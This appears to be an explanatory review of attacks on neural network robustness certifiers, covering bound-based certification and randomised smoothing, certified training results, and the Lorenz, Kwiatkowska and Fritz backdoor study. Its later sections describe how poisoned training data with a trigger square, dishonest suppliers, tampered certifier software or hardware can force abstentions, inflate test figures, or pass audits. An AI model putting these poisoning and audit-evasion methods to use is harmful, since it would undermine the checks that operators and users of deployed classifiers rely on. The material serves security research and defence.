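# Training-Time Attacks on Neural Network Certifiers

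## Network certifiers, data poisoning and backdoors

A neural network certifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's prediction stays the same for every input in a set around a given input. Engineers want such proofs because image classifiers, malware detectors and similar systems can change their answer when someone alters the input by an amount too small for a person to notice. Each proof rules this out for one input. When the certifier finds no proof, a system that relies on it must abstain and hand the case to a fallback, such as a person, a simpler model, a slower certifier or a refusal.

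In a training-time attack on a network certifier, the attacker adds data to the training set or supplies the finished model so that certification later becomes meaningless or fails whenever the attacker chooses. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) describe their paper, *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, as the first systematic analysis of such attacks. The subject combines research on proving that networks are robust with research on corrupting their training.

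### Certificates, soundness and completeness

An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to an ordinary input x but gets a different label from the network f, so f(x′) ≠ f(x). The perturbation set S(x) defines which inputs count as close; in most work, it contains every input within a distance ε of x. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice for images, each pixel value may change by at most ε. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to eight brightness levels in an 8-bit image. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others stay the same.

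An attack algorithm can search S(x) for an adversarial example, but a failed search does not prove that none exists, since a better algorithm may find one. A certifier analyzes all of S(x) at once. Lorenz and colleagues write its result as a function C, where C(x) = 1 (a certificate) if the certifier proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x), and C(x) = 0 otherwise. A value of 0 can mean either that an adversarial example exists or that the proof method was too weak to rule one out.

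This definition refers to the label the network predicts, whether or not that label is correct. Papers on training usually use a stricter definition, in which every point in S(x) must receive the true label. The first definition gives certified robustness, the share of predictions with a certificate, and the second gives certified accuracy, the share that are both correct and certified. If "cat" is one of ten equally common classes, a network that always predicts "cat" has a certified robustness of 100 per cent and a certified accuracy of 10 per cent.

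A certifier is sound if it never certifies a non-robust prediction, and complete if it certifies every robust one. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, also distinguishes deterministic certifiers, which never certify a non-robust input, from probabilistic ones, which may do so with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1 per cent.

Certifiers that are both sound and complete can be very slow. Most networks in this literature use the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes a positive number on and turns a negative one into zero. Once we know which ReLUs pass and which block, the network is a linear function and the robustness question is easy. But if n of them can switch somewhere inside S(x), there may be as many as 2ⁿ patterns to examine. Nobody knows a method that avoids this growth in every case, and the problem is NP-complete. *The 7th International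 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of networks that encode logical formulas. Each input, between 0 and 1, stands for a true-or-false variable. Half of the hidden layer computes the formula, and the other half detects inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network can reach a certain output if and only if some assignment of the variables makes the formula true. A certifier that always answered such questions quickly would solve the satisfiability problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

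Even approximating the certified radius is hard. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would certify. Practical certifiers therefore remain sound but give up some completeness.

### How bounds pass through a network

A classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A bound-based certifier computes a lower and an upper bound on each logit over all inputs in the perturbation set S(x). If the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bounds for all other classes, every input in S(x) gets the same label.

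A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the method. Let x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, and let

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
- logit A = h1 + h2
- logit B = 0.4.

At the given input, h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0.3, so A = 0.7 and the network predicts A. Over the perturbation set, x1 ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.1 to 0.3.

Interval bounds carry only a minimum and a maximum from step to step. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and so does h1. The sum x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and so does h2. Adding the two minimums gives A ≥ 0.3. Since 0.3 is less than 0.4, the certifier cannot rule out that B wins, and certification fails.

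Yet the prediction is robust. For h1 to reach its minimum x2 must be 0.3, and for h2 to reach its minimum x2 must be 0.1. Both cannot happen at once, and the intervals have lost this fact. Linear bounds keep it by expressing each neuron in terms of the inputs. Both ReLUs receive only positive numbers here, so they pass their arguments on unchanged, and

A = (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 0.5) = 2·x1 − 0.5.

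The terms in x2 cancel. With x1 at least 0.5, A is at least 0.5, which exceeds 0.4, and the certifier issues a certificate.

In a larger network, the inputs to some ReLUs can be either negative or positive. With ε = 0.3, for example, x1 − x2 would range from −0.2 to 1.0. The certifier then encloses the ReLU curve between two straight lines. The upper line runs from (−0.2, 0) to (1, 1), and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The region between them includes values the neuron cannot produce, and this looseness grows from layer to layer. CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used linear certifiers, work this way. A complete verifier removes the looseness by branch and bound. It splits the problem into one case where a given ReLU passes its input and another where it outputs zero, bounds each case separately, and keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found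 an adversarial example. For a network of l layers with w neurons each, Li and colleagues put the worst-case complexity on the order of lw² for intervals, lw³ for linear bounds, and 2^(lw) for complete methods.

The example also shows that a certificate depends on the margin between the outputs, compared with how far they move within S(x) and how much slack the bounds add. At the given input A leads B by 0.3. Within the perturbation set A can fall by 0.2, but the interval calculation allows for a fall of 0.4. The linear certifier therefore needs a lead of more than 0.2, and the interval certifier needs a lead of more than 0.4. Suppose training had left B at 0.55 instead. The network would still predict A, and its accuracy would not change, because accuracy depends only on which output is larger. But at x1 = 0.5 logit B would be larger, so no sound certifier could certify the input.

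The slack depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. One set of problems in the competition comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs that can switch within the perturbation set. The set has 120 problems, including some on the original networks. SuperSimple, a baseline that tries an attack and then linear bounds without branching, solved 43 per cent of them. The strongest verifiers solved them all, so the rewriting only slowed them down.

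### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box and proves something about a new classifier built on top of it. To classify x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x many times, lets the network label each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. Let pA be the probability of that label under the noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed prediction is then constant within the ℓ2 radius

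R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The formula comes from bounding how much a shift of the input can change the vote. If an attacker moves x by a vector of length r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is a plane perpendicular to the shift. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and that of B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The two are equal exactly when r = R. This certificate therefore also depends on a margin, here the one between the two vote shares. With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.64 when pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, but only about 0.13 when pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.4.

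Nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a real network, so the procedure estimates them from samples, which makes the certificate probabilistic. It uses a cautious lower limit for pA and upper limit for pB, and abstains when the lower limit for pA is not above the upper limit for pB. In the common variant that sets pB to 1 − pA, this happens when the lower limit for pA is not above one half. If 520 of 1,000 noisy copies vote for A, the lower limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 0.47 and the procedure abstains. If 52,000 of 100,000 copies vote for A, the lower limit is about 0.515 and the procedure issues a certificate, but with σ = 0.5 its radius R is only about 0.02. A system that needs protection up to some distance ε must also treat any R below ε as a missing certificate.

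Smoothing scales well because it needs only the network's predicted labels. In the survey by Li and colleagues, it was the only family of methods to reach ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs, while bound-based methods reached only TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels. However, smoothing must run the network many times for each prediction, and its guarantees are strongest under the ℓ2 norm rather than ℓ∞.

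### Training a network so that certification succeeds

Ordinary training minimises the average of a loss, a number that is small when the network favours the right class. To make a network robust one would rather minimise the worst loss over the perturbation set:

min over the weights θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ].

Computing the inner maximum is as hard as computing an exact certificate, so all practical methods use a lower or upper bound instead.

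Adversarial training estimates the maximum loss over S(x) from below. It runs an attack, typically projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves S(x). The network then trains on the resulting point. Certified training estimates the maximum from above by computing the loss on a certifier's bounds. In the two-neuron example, with A as the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is 0.554 at the input itself. The worst loss inside the perturbation set is 0.644, at x1 = 0.5, and a good attack would find it. Interval bounds, which put A at 0.3, give 0.744. Minimising the interval loss favours weights that widen A's lead and keep the intervals narrow.

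Interval bound propagation (IBP) is certified training with interval bounds. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the original recipe, in which the loss is κ times the clean loss plus (1 − κ) times the interval loss. Over hundreds of passes through the data, κ falls from 1 to 0 while the perturbation size ε grows to its final value. Training is unstable without this gradual start. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the intermediate layers and linear bounds for the final outputs, which gives tighter bounds early in training, then shifts to pure intervals as training proceeds.

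Surprisingly, the loosest bounds, intervals, train better networks than tighter bounds do. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the smoother loss that intervals produce. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) likewise reports that tighter relaxations make the loss jump where the optimiser needs it to vary gradually.

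Pure interval training lowers ordinary accuracy considerably, so current methods combine interval and adversarial estimates of the worst-case loss. MTL-IBP minimises α times the interval loss plus (1 − α) times the adversarial loss. SABR computes intervals over a smaller box inside S(x), centred near a point found by an attack. The resulting losses are no longer true upper bounds on the worst case, but the certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

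Networks trained only with adversarial training resist attacks, but verifiers can rarely prove them robust. Melis and colleagues gave a leading verifier 1,000 seconds for each of ten inputs to adversarially trained networks, and it certified none. The sample is small, and Li and colleagues note that complete methods can certify small adversarially trained networks. Still, De Palma describes such failures as typical.

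### What certifiers can handle in 2026

The broadest comparison is the July 2026 competition, in which thirteen programs attempted 3,373 main-track problems on networks with between a few hundred and 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its two developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second.

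That total mixes very easy problems with very hard ones, and the results on the largest network make certifiers look stronger than they are. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for that network, VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But in some of them only one pixel could vary, and the time budget averaged 20 minutes per problem. On networks for CIFAR-100, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and a limit of 100 seconds, the winner solved 80 per cent of a set from which the proposers had removed the easiest problems. On two small vision transformers, with about 70,000 parameters each, it solved 61.5 per cent.

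For a system that certifies its own predictions, the networks produced by certified training matter more. In the table, Melis and colleagues compare their method AD-CERT, which uses an adversarially trained "teacher" to help train a certifiable network, with the teachers themselves. The last two columns give Ladner and colleagues' results for networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for the competition. All the networks have seven layers, and all figures are percentages.

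| Data and ε (ℓ∞) | Teacher, standard accuracy | AD-CERT, standard accuracy | AD-CERT, certified accuracy | MTL-IBP, standard accuracy | MTL-IBP, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 99.25 | 98.53 | – | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 93.98 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 79.21 | 65.08 | 83.54 | 66.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 57.19 | 35.49 |
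| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 40.06 | 28.19 | 41.21 | 27.81 |

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks can be made certifiable with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network certifiable at ε = 8/255 is about 20 percentage points less accurate than its teacher, and its predictions are both correct and certified on just over a third of the images. SortNet, a different architecture, raises that share to 40.39 per cent.

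Small differences between methods deserve little weight. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, MTL-IBP has a certified accuracy of 64.41 per cent and a standard accuracy of 78.82 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Networks that Kaulen and colleagues trained with the same method score higher on both. This fits their main finding that earlier papers often tuned methods poorly and compared single settings, which made recent progress look larger than it was. Once they tuned every method across the whole trade-off between standard and certified accuracy, no method was best everywhere. SABR tended to do best when standard accuracy was the priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy was.

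Running time remains an obstacle even for networks trained to be certifiable. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 test images undecided across six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The undecided share was 14 per cent for the widest CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. The best program in the competition solved 38 of 60 problems in a selection weighted towards hard ones. Incomplete methods are far quicker. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) measured 0.18 to 0.24 seconds per MNIST image on a network of 191,000 parameters, and 2.6 seconds per problem on a logistics model of 105.8 million parameters, in *Veriphi*. The larger model's figure comes from ten problems, and the project began at a hackathon. They also claim that IBP fails on CIFAR-10, but this probably reflects how they trained their networks, since well-tuned IBP reaches 55.99 per cent certified accuracy at 2/255 in the comparison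 by Melis and colleagues.

A program that implements a sound algorithm can also have bugs. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth overall, still gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. A false proof is detected only if another program finds a counterexample, and some problem sets contain few or none. On the vision transformer set, ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, while no other program claimed more than 123. The set's proposers had filtered out inputs with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, so ACT's score may reflect a real advance or a bug.

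### Data poisoning and backdoors

The discussion so far has assumed that the network is already trained. A certificate applies to a particular set of weights, and anything a sound certifier proves about those weights is true regardless of who produced them. Data poisoning and backdoor attacks influence what the weights are.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training data or alters existing ones. This is practical with large training sets because developers often collect them from the web or from unvetted users. Some attackers want the model to make an error on one chosen input, while others want it to do badly on all inputs. Poisoning researchers often call the second kind an availability attack, but Lorenz and colleagues use that term for making a model abstain.

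A backdoor is a learned response to a trigger, a pattern that ordinary inputs do not contain. The attacker plants this response during training and later adds the trigger to any input whose output he wants to change. For example, an attacker might paste a small white square into the corner of 500 photographs in a training set of 50,000 and label all 500 "truck". The network can lower its loss on these pictures by associating the square with trucks, whatever else they show. Test photographs contain no square, so measured accuracy stays normal and the developer notices nothing wrong. Once the model is in use, adding a white square to a picture of a dog makes the model classify it as a truck.

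Triggers include patterns of a few pixels, changes invisible to the eye, and ordinary objects. Lorenz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which stickers on traffic signs and special glasses on a person's face worked as triggers in the physical world. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a label that a human checker would accept, and the altered image alone creates the association between the trigger and the label.

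What an attacker can do depends on their access. With indirect access, they can only add or alter some of the training data, and the developer runs the training. With direct access, they control the training procedure, including the loss, or supply the trained model. Direct access is a strong assumption but a plausible one, because many companies buy finished models from suppliers who will not share their data or methods, and the cost of training large models encourages this practice.

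A trigger differs from an adversarial perturbation in ways that affect certification. An attacker computes a new adversarial perturbation for an existing network, usually for one input, and keeps it within ε. A trigger is a fixed pattern that the attacker has prepared the network to respond to, and it can be any size. The white square changes some pixels from black to white, a change of 1 on the brightness scale, while a typical certificate covers changes of up to 8/255. The picture with the square is therefore outside the clean picture's perturbation set, and a valid certificate for the clean picture does not cover it. Most backdoors aim to produce a wrong label, but an attacker with the same access can instead leave the label unchanged and reduce the margin on which the certificate depends.

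## Offline and online certification, and where each can be attacked

The harm from a backdoor that removes certificates depends on when the certifier runs. In offline certification, the developer runs it on a held-out test set before deployment to estimate how often the network's predictions are robust. In online certification, the deployed system runs it on every live input and abstains when the certifier finds no proof.

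### What the two uses guarantee

Offline certification averages the certifier's result C(x) over a test set of n inputs:

certified robustness = (C(x₁) + C(x₂) + … + C(xₙ)) / n.

The average estimates the probability that the certifier succeeds on a new input from the test distribution D. Developers use it to judge a network before release and to compare training methods.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that a network's accuracy under attacks of size at most ε is at least as high as its certified accuracy, the share of inputs on which its prediction is both certified and correct. They assume that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, and that the true label never changes within ε of an ordinary input. If an attacker adds a change δ of size at most ε to an input x drawn from D, the true label therefore stays the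 same. If the network's prediction on x was correct and certified, the network gives x + δ the same label, which is still correct. The AD-CERT network with a certified accuracy of 35.84 per cent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 will therefore keep at least that accuracy, apart from sampling error, against every possible attack within ε.

Online certification replaces the network f with a function that returns f(x) if C(x) = 1 and abstains otherwise. Its guarantee applies to each input separately and requires no assumption about how inputs are distributed. Suppose an attacker changes an input x₀ by at most ε and submits the result, x. Since x₀ lies within ε of x, it belongs to the perturbation set S(x). If C(x) = 1, the network gives every input in S(x) the same label, so f(x) = f(x₀).

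An online certificate proves that no change within ε altered the label. Lorenz and colleagues describe it more broadly, as a guarantee that no attacker manipulated the input. But an attacker may have changed the input within ε without affecting the label, or changed it by far more than ε, in which case the original lies outside S(x) and the certificate does not cover it.

Online use also requires speed. Mangal and colleagues cite results from 2021 in which leading verifiers needed as much as five minutes per input to settle up to 80 per cent of cases on a small, adversarially trained network. They consider both randomised smoothing and linear bounds too slow for runtime use and recommend Lipschitz-based certifiers, which some of them helped to develop. Such a certifier computes in advance a bound K on how much the gap between the highest logit and any other can change per unit of distance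 the input moves. A gap of Δ then guarantees the label within a distance of Δ/K, so at runtime the system only has to divide the gap by K. Their judgement of linear bounds seems too broad for small networks, since Deshmukh and colleagues measured roughly 0.2 seconds per MNIST image. A malware scanner could tolerate that delay, but a car's camera system probably could not. With any method, a system that runs out of time before finding a proof must abstain.

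### Why an offline figure does not extend to triggered inputs

An offline figure is a statistical estimate, valid for inputs from the same distribution as the test set. Lorenz and colleagues argue that it is therefore irrelevant to the inputs an attacker sends to a network with a backdoor. In their MNIST experiments, described in the next section, such a network received certificates for 94.4 per cent of ordinary test images at ε = 0.05. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is √(0.944 × 0.056 / 10,000), or about 0.0023, so the 95 per cent sampling margin is about ±0.45 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, which is more cautious and holds for any distribution, gives ±1.36 points. With either margin, the developer knows the certified share for ordinary digits quite precisely.

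The trigger is a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the upper left corner, where MNIST images are normally black. Almost no ordinary image contains such a square, so the triggered images follow a different distribution, D′.

Since C(x) is always 0 or 1, the certified shares under D and D′ can differ by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. The probability of a white square in the corner is about 0 under D and 1 under D′. The distance is therefore about 1, and the certified share under D′ could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Adding ordinary test images would narrow the margin around 94.4 per cent, but not this range.

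The offline estimate did transfer to triggered images when the network had no backdoor. With certified training and no attack, the certifier succeeded on 94.8 per cent of ordinary images and the same percentage of triggered ones. The trigger, a small white square, has little effect on a network that hasn't been trained to respond to it. When the attacker trained the network to respond to the square, the certifier succeeded on only 20.5 per cent of triggered images. The developer would not have noticed the attack from the offline figures, which were 94.8 per cent for the network without the backdoor and 94.4 per cent for the one with it.

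Drawing the test set from the same poisoned collection as the training set does not help much either. If 1 per cent of the test images carry the trigger and the certifier fails on all of them, the average falls by less than one point.

The offline figure remains a good estimate for ordinary inputs, so calling it irrelevant would be too strong. If 1 per cent of live inputs carried the trigger, the certified share of all traffic would be 0.99 × 94.4 + 0.01 × 20.5, or about 93.7 per cent. But the attacker decides which inputs carry the trigger, and for those inputs the average is far too high, since only 20.5 per cent of them would be certified.

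The certification theorems still hold under this attack, because the white square changes some pixels by 20 times the ε of 0.05 and so takes the image out of the clean image's perturbation set. The theorem about certified accuracy covers every distribution that an attacker can produce from D with changes of at most ε, and D′ is not one of them. The certificates for 20.5 per cent of the triggered images are also valid, because the network's label is constant within 0.05 of each of those images. Lorenz and colleagues themselves write that breaking the guarantees of a sound certifier is mathematically impossible. The mistake is to apply an average from the test set to a kind of input that the test set did not contain.

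A dishonest supplier can undermine an offline figure even without a trigger. The sampling margin above assumes that the supplier could not tailor the network to the test inputs. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) study cryptographic audits, in which a provider proves that a model is accurate on an audit set without revealing the model or its training data. They show that an attacker can pass such an audit with over 99 per cent accuracy using a model that scores less than 30 per cent on fresh samples from the same distribution.

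The attacker must know the audit set. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes one construction in which the attacker puts the audit inputs into the training data with their correct labels and adds further points close to them. A decision tree trained on this data overfits to the audit set, and the attacker can set its accuracy on other inputs almost independently of its accuracy on the audit set. The attack changes only the training data, so a proof that the provider followed the training procedure does not expose it.

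This result concerns accuracy. A robustness audit would make the same construction harder, because the model would have to keep its label throughout the perturbation set of every audit input, and any point that pulls it towards another label would have to lie farther from those inputs. Certifiers can only handle small ε for images, however, so an attacker would still have a lot of room outside the perturbation sets. Public benchmarks such as MNIST offer no protection, since every supplier can download their test images. For a meaningful offline figure, a buyer needs test inputs that the supplier has never seen, and even those will not contain an unknown trigger.

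### What online certification changes

Online certification removes the false assurance. When a triggered image arrives, the system runs the certifier on that image instead of relying on the 94.4 per cent from the test set, and abstains if the certifier finds no proof. A distribution shift may make proofs rarer, but a sound certifier will not certify a prediction that is not robust.

The drawback is that an attacker can target abstention. With the network above, an online system would abstain on 5.6 per cent of ordinary images and on 79.5 per cent of triggered ones. Because the certifier was incomplete, some of these predictions may be robust, but the system must abstain on them too. The attacker only has to reduce the margin between the logits, or loosen the bounds, until the proof fails and the fallback takes over. The predicted label can stay correct. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable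 to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2023), the published version of the study, reports that poisoning 1 per cent of the training data can make a model abstain on up to 100 per cent of triggered inputs. The harm this does depends on the fallback, which a later section covers.

An attacker can also force abstentions without tampering with training. Mangal and colleagues mention in a footnote that a failed check carries no guarantee and that an attacker can exploit such failures to make a model less useful. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, with x1 = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the linear certifier proves that logit A is at least 0.5, which exceeds logit B at 0.4. Suppose an attacker lowers x1 to 0.52, which is within ε. Logit A is now 2 × 0.52 − 0.5 = 0.54, so the network still predicts A, as certified. But the perturbation set is now centered on the new input,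 so x1 can go as low as 0.42, where logit A is only 0.34. This is less than logit B, so no sound certifier can certify the new input.

A certificate for x protects the label of every input within ε, but it does not ensure that those inputs can also be certified at radius ε. For that, the label must be constant within 2ε of x, and the certifier must be able to prove it. In the example, the label changes at x1 = 0.45, only 0.15 from the original input, when 0.2 is required. A Lipschitz-based certifier makes this condition easy to check, because moving an input by ε lowers Δ/K by at most ε. Any input with a certified radius of at least 2ε therefore keeps a certificate at radius ε after any change within ε.

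This condition does not stop a backdoor whose trigger is larger than ε. A backdoor also saves the attacker work once the system is running, because they can add the same white square to every input.

### Points of entry

Lorenz and colleagues divide attackers by whether their access is direct or indirect. This division covers the first three points of entry below. Attackers can also target the certifier, the hardware and the live inputs, and some of these attacks require no influence on training.

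**Training data.** An attacker needs only indirect access to the training data. Lorenz and colleagues consider only attackers who can add samples, which is a weaker power than editing existing ones. Their attack adds triggered images with random labels. The attacker must know the type of data and the possible labels, but not the network or the training method. In one of their hypothetical examples, an app store scans submissions for malware with a model trained on public malware collections. The attacker poisons such a collection, using an inconspicuous piece of code as the trigger. If the attacker puts that code in a popular library, other developers will unknowingly submit apps that contain the trigger.

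**Outsourced training.** A company that trains a model for a customer can directly optimize it for high accuracy and many certificates on ordinary inputs, but few certificates on triggered ones. Knowing the customer's ε and type of certifier helps, because the attack loss uses the same kind of bounds as the certifier. In another example from Lorenz and colleagues, a supplier to a car manufacturer plants a backdoor in a traffic sign classifier that is triggered by a small sticker on a sign. Any car of that make that passes the sign may have to hand control back to its driver.

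**Pretrained components.** A developer may download part of a model, such as a network that turns images into features, and train only the remaining layers. Some smoothing systems also place a ready-made denoiser in front of the classifier. The publisher of such a component can edit its weights by hand as well as train them. However, the developer's further training may weaken a backdoor planted this way, so the publisher has to guess how people will use the component. Methods that rely on a teacher network, such as AD-CERT, add another possible route if the developer downloads the teacher, although a backdoor in the teacher would still have to pass to the network that learns from it.

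**Certifier software.** An attacker who can replace the certifier can make it certify everything or nothing. If the program has numerical errors, the attacker may not need to replace it. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) shows that randomized smoothing loses its guarantee when a computer works with limited precision. In the paper's example, the procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example exists at a distance of 0.8. The supplier of a network can search for weights that cause such errors in the customer's certifier. False certificates are worse than missing ones in both uses, because they inflate the offline figure and let an online system accept predictions it should reject.

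**Deployment hardware.** A certificate applies only to a particular set of weights and, strictly, to a particular way of doing the arithmetic. If someone alters the weights in a device's memory after the evaluation, the offline figure no longer describes the running network. The effect on online certification depends on which weights the certifier reads. If it reads the altered weights, its proofs hold for the altered network, which may earn fewer certificates or give wrong labels. If it runs on another machine with the original weights, it may certify a prediction that the altered network made. Lipschitz-based certifiers need special care because the stored constant K is valid only for the weights used to compute it.

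**Live inputs.** Every attack that uses a trigger also needs access to live inputs, because the trigger has to appear in what the deployed system receives. This is easy for a person who submits files to a scanner. It is harder with a camera, although stickers and glasses have worked in experiments. Without a backdoor, the attacker has to find small changes that push an input towards the edge of its class, as in the two-neuron example.

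| Point of entry | Access needed | What the attacker must know | Effect on offline use | Effect on online use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Indirect: add samples to a source the developer uses | Type of data and labels | Figure does not cover triggered inputs | Abstention on triggered inputs |
| Outsourced training | Direct: control the training or supply the model | The task; ideally also ε and the type of certifier | Figure does not cover triggered inputs, and may be inflated if the test set is known | Abstention on triggered inputs |
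| Pretrained components | Direct, but only to one part of the model | How developers will use and retrain the component | Figure does not cover triggered inputs, if the backdoor survives | Abstention on triggered inputs, if the backdoor survives |
| Certifier software | Replace the program, or supply a network that exploits its errors | The program's code and numerical precision | Figure can be too high or too low | False certificates or needless abstention |
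| Deployment hardware | Change the weights or the arithmetic after evaluation | Where the device stores the weights and which ones matter | Figure describes a different network | Abstention, wrong labels, or certificates for the wrong network |
| Live inputs | Submit inputs or alter what the system observes | The trigger or, without a backdoor, enough about the network to find weak inputs | Figure does not cover inputs unlike the test set | Abstention on the chosen inputs |

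The table lists the effects on certificates, but several of these points of entry also allow an ordinary backdoor, whose wrong labels can pass an online check. For example, if the network classifies a triggered picture of a dog and every input within ε of it as "truck", the certificate is valid even though the label is wrong. A later section covers such cases.

### How feasible is the access?

The attack needs so few poisoned images that one person could produce them with a short script. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the 1 per cent that Lorenz and colleagues added comes to 600. In one series of tests on a network with ordinary training, half that number, 300 images, reduced certified robustness on triggered inputs from 88.3 to 8.9 per cent at ε = 0.02. The German traffic sign data has about 39,000 training images, so 1 per cent is about 390.

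The attacker must also get the poisoned images into the training set and keep them there. Lorenz and colleagues consider this relatively easy, but their experiments begin with the poison already in place. The random labels must also survive. If the developer labels the images in-house, the triggered digits will get their correct labels, and the attacker will need a clean-label method. Manual checks offer some protection for small collections. Someone who inspects 200 random images from the poisoned MNIST set would expect to see about two with the white square, and would have about a 14 per cent chance of seeing none of the 600. A less conspicuous trigger would improve the attacker's chances of going unnoticed.

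Collections scraped from the web are too large for anyone to inspect in full, and strangers can contribute to them. But the number of poisoned images an attacker needs might grow with the collection. Poisoning one per cent of a collection of 400 million images would take four million images, compared with 600 for MNIST. Lorenz and colleagues varied the share of poison only on MNIST, so we cannot tell from their results whether a larger collection requires the same share or roughly the same number of images.

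The training data for networks that bound-based certifiers can handle often does not come from the web. Many of these networks are small classifiers, which developers can train on tens of thousands of examples from known sources. The risk is higher for tasks where outsiders necessarily supply the examples, as with malware samples. Certified training also provides some protection. The fall to 20.5 per cent came from an attacker with direct access. When Lorenz and colleagues only added poisoned data and the developer used certified training at the same ε of 0.05, the certifier still succeeded on 93.6 per cent of triggered images. The same kind of poisoning was much more effective at smaller values of ε, for reasons the next section examines.

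Supply-chain attacks are easier once a customer has accepted the supplier, who then needs no further access to plant the backdoor. The results of Luck and colleagues suggest that even a cryptographic audit may not catch a supplier who knows the audit set in advance. It is harder to judge how often customers of certified models depend on outside suppliers. The expense of training is less of a reason to buy a network with only a few hundred thousand parameters, since customers can train one themselves. But suppliers are reluctant to share their data and methods for small models too, particularly in industries such as car manufacturing, where companies buy complete components. Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks, so its users have more reason to download weights from a public repository and are more exposed to whoever published them.

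## Backdoors that stop bound-based certifiers from certifying

Lorenz and colleagues built two backdoors that make a bound-based certifier fail on triggered inputs, one for direct and one for indirect access. They posted the first version of the study in August 2021 as *Backdoor Attacks on Network Certification via Data Poisoning* and later retitled it *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*. The final version, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, appeared in 2023 at AISec, a workshop at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. Between the first and final abstracts, the emphasis shifted from an attack that makes the certifier useless to an attacker who can force a system onto its fallback.

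### What the attacker wants

An ordinary backdoor has to keep the network accurate on clean inputs and make it give the attacker's chosen label on triggered ones. A backdoor against certification has three goals, where t(x) is the image x with the trigger added:

- high accuracy on clean inputs, so f(x) = y as often as possible
- high certified robustness on clean inputs, so C(x) = 1 as often as possible
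- low certified robustness on triggered inputs, so C(t(x)) = 1 as rarely as possible.

The second goal is necessary because a customer who cares about certification will measure certified robustness before deployment, and a low result on clean inputs would reveal the attack. An honest developer also has the first two goals, so the attacker only has to add the third to normal training.

The third goal, preventing certification, requires the network to become less confident when the trigger is present, or at least less stable around the triggered image. By contrast, the white square that means "truck" in the earlier example makes the network confident in one class, which produces the wide margin that certification requires. A backdoor that prevents certification doesn't have to favour any particular class, which is why defences that search for a shortcut to one target class missed it.

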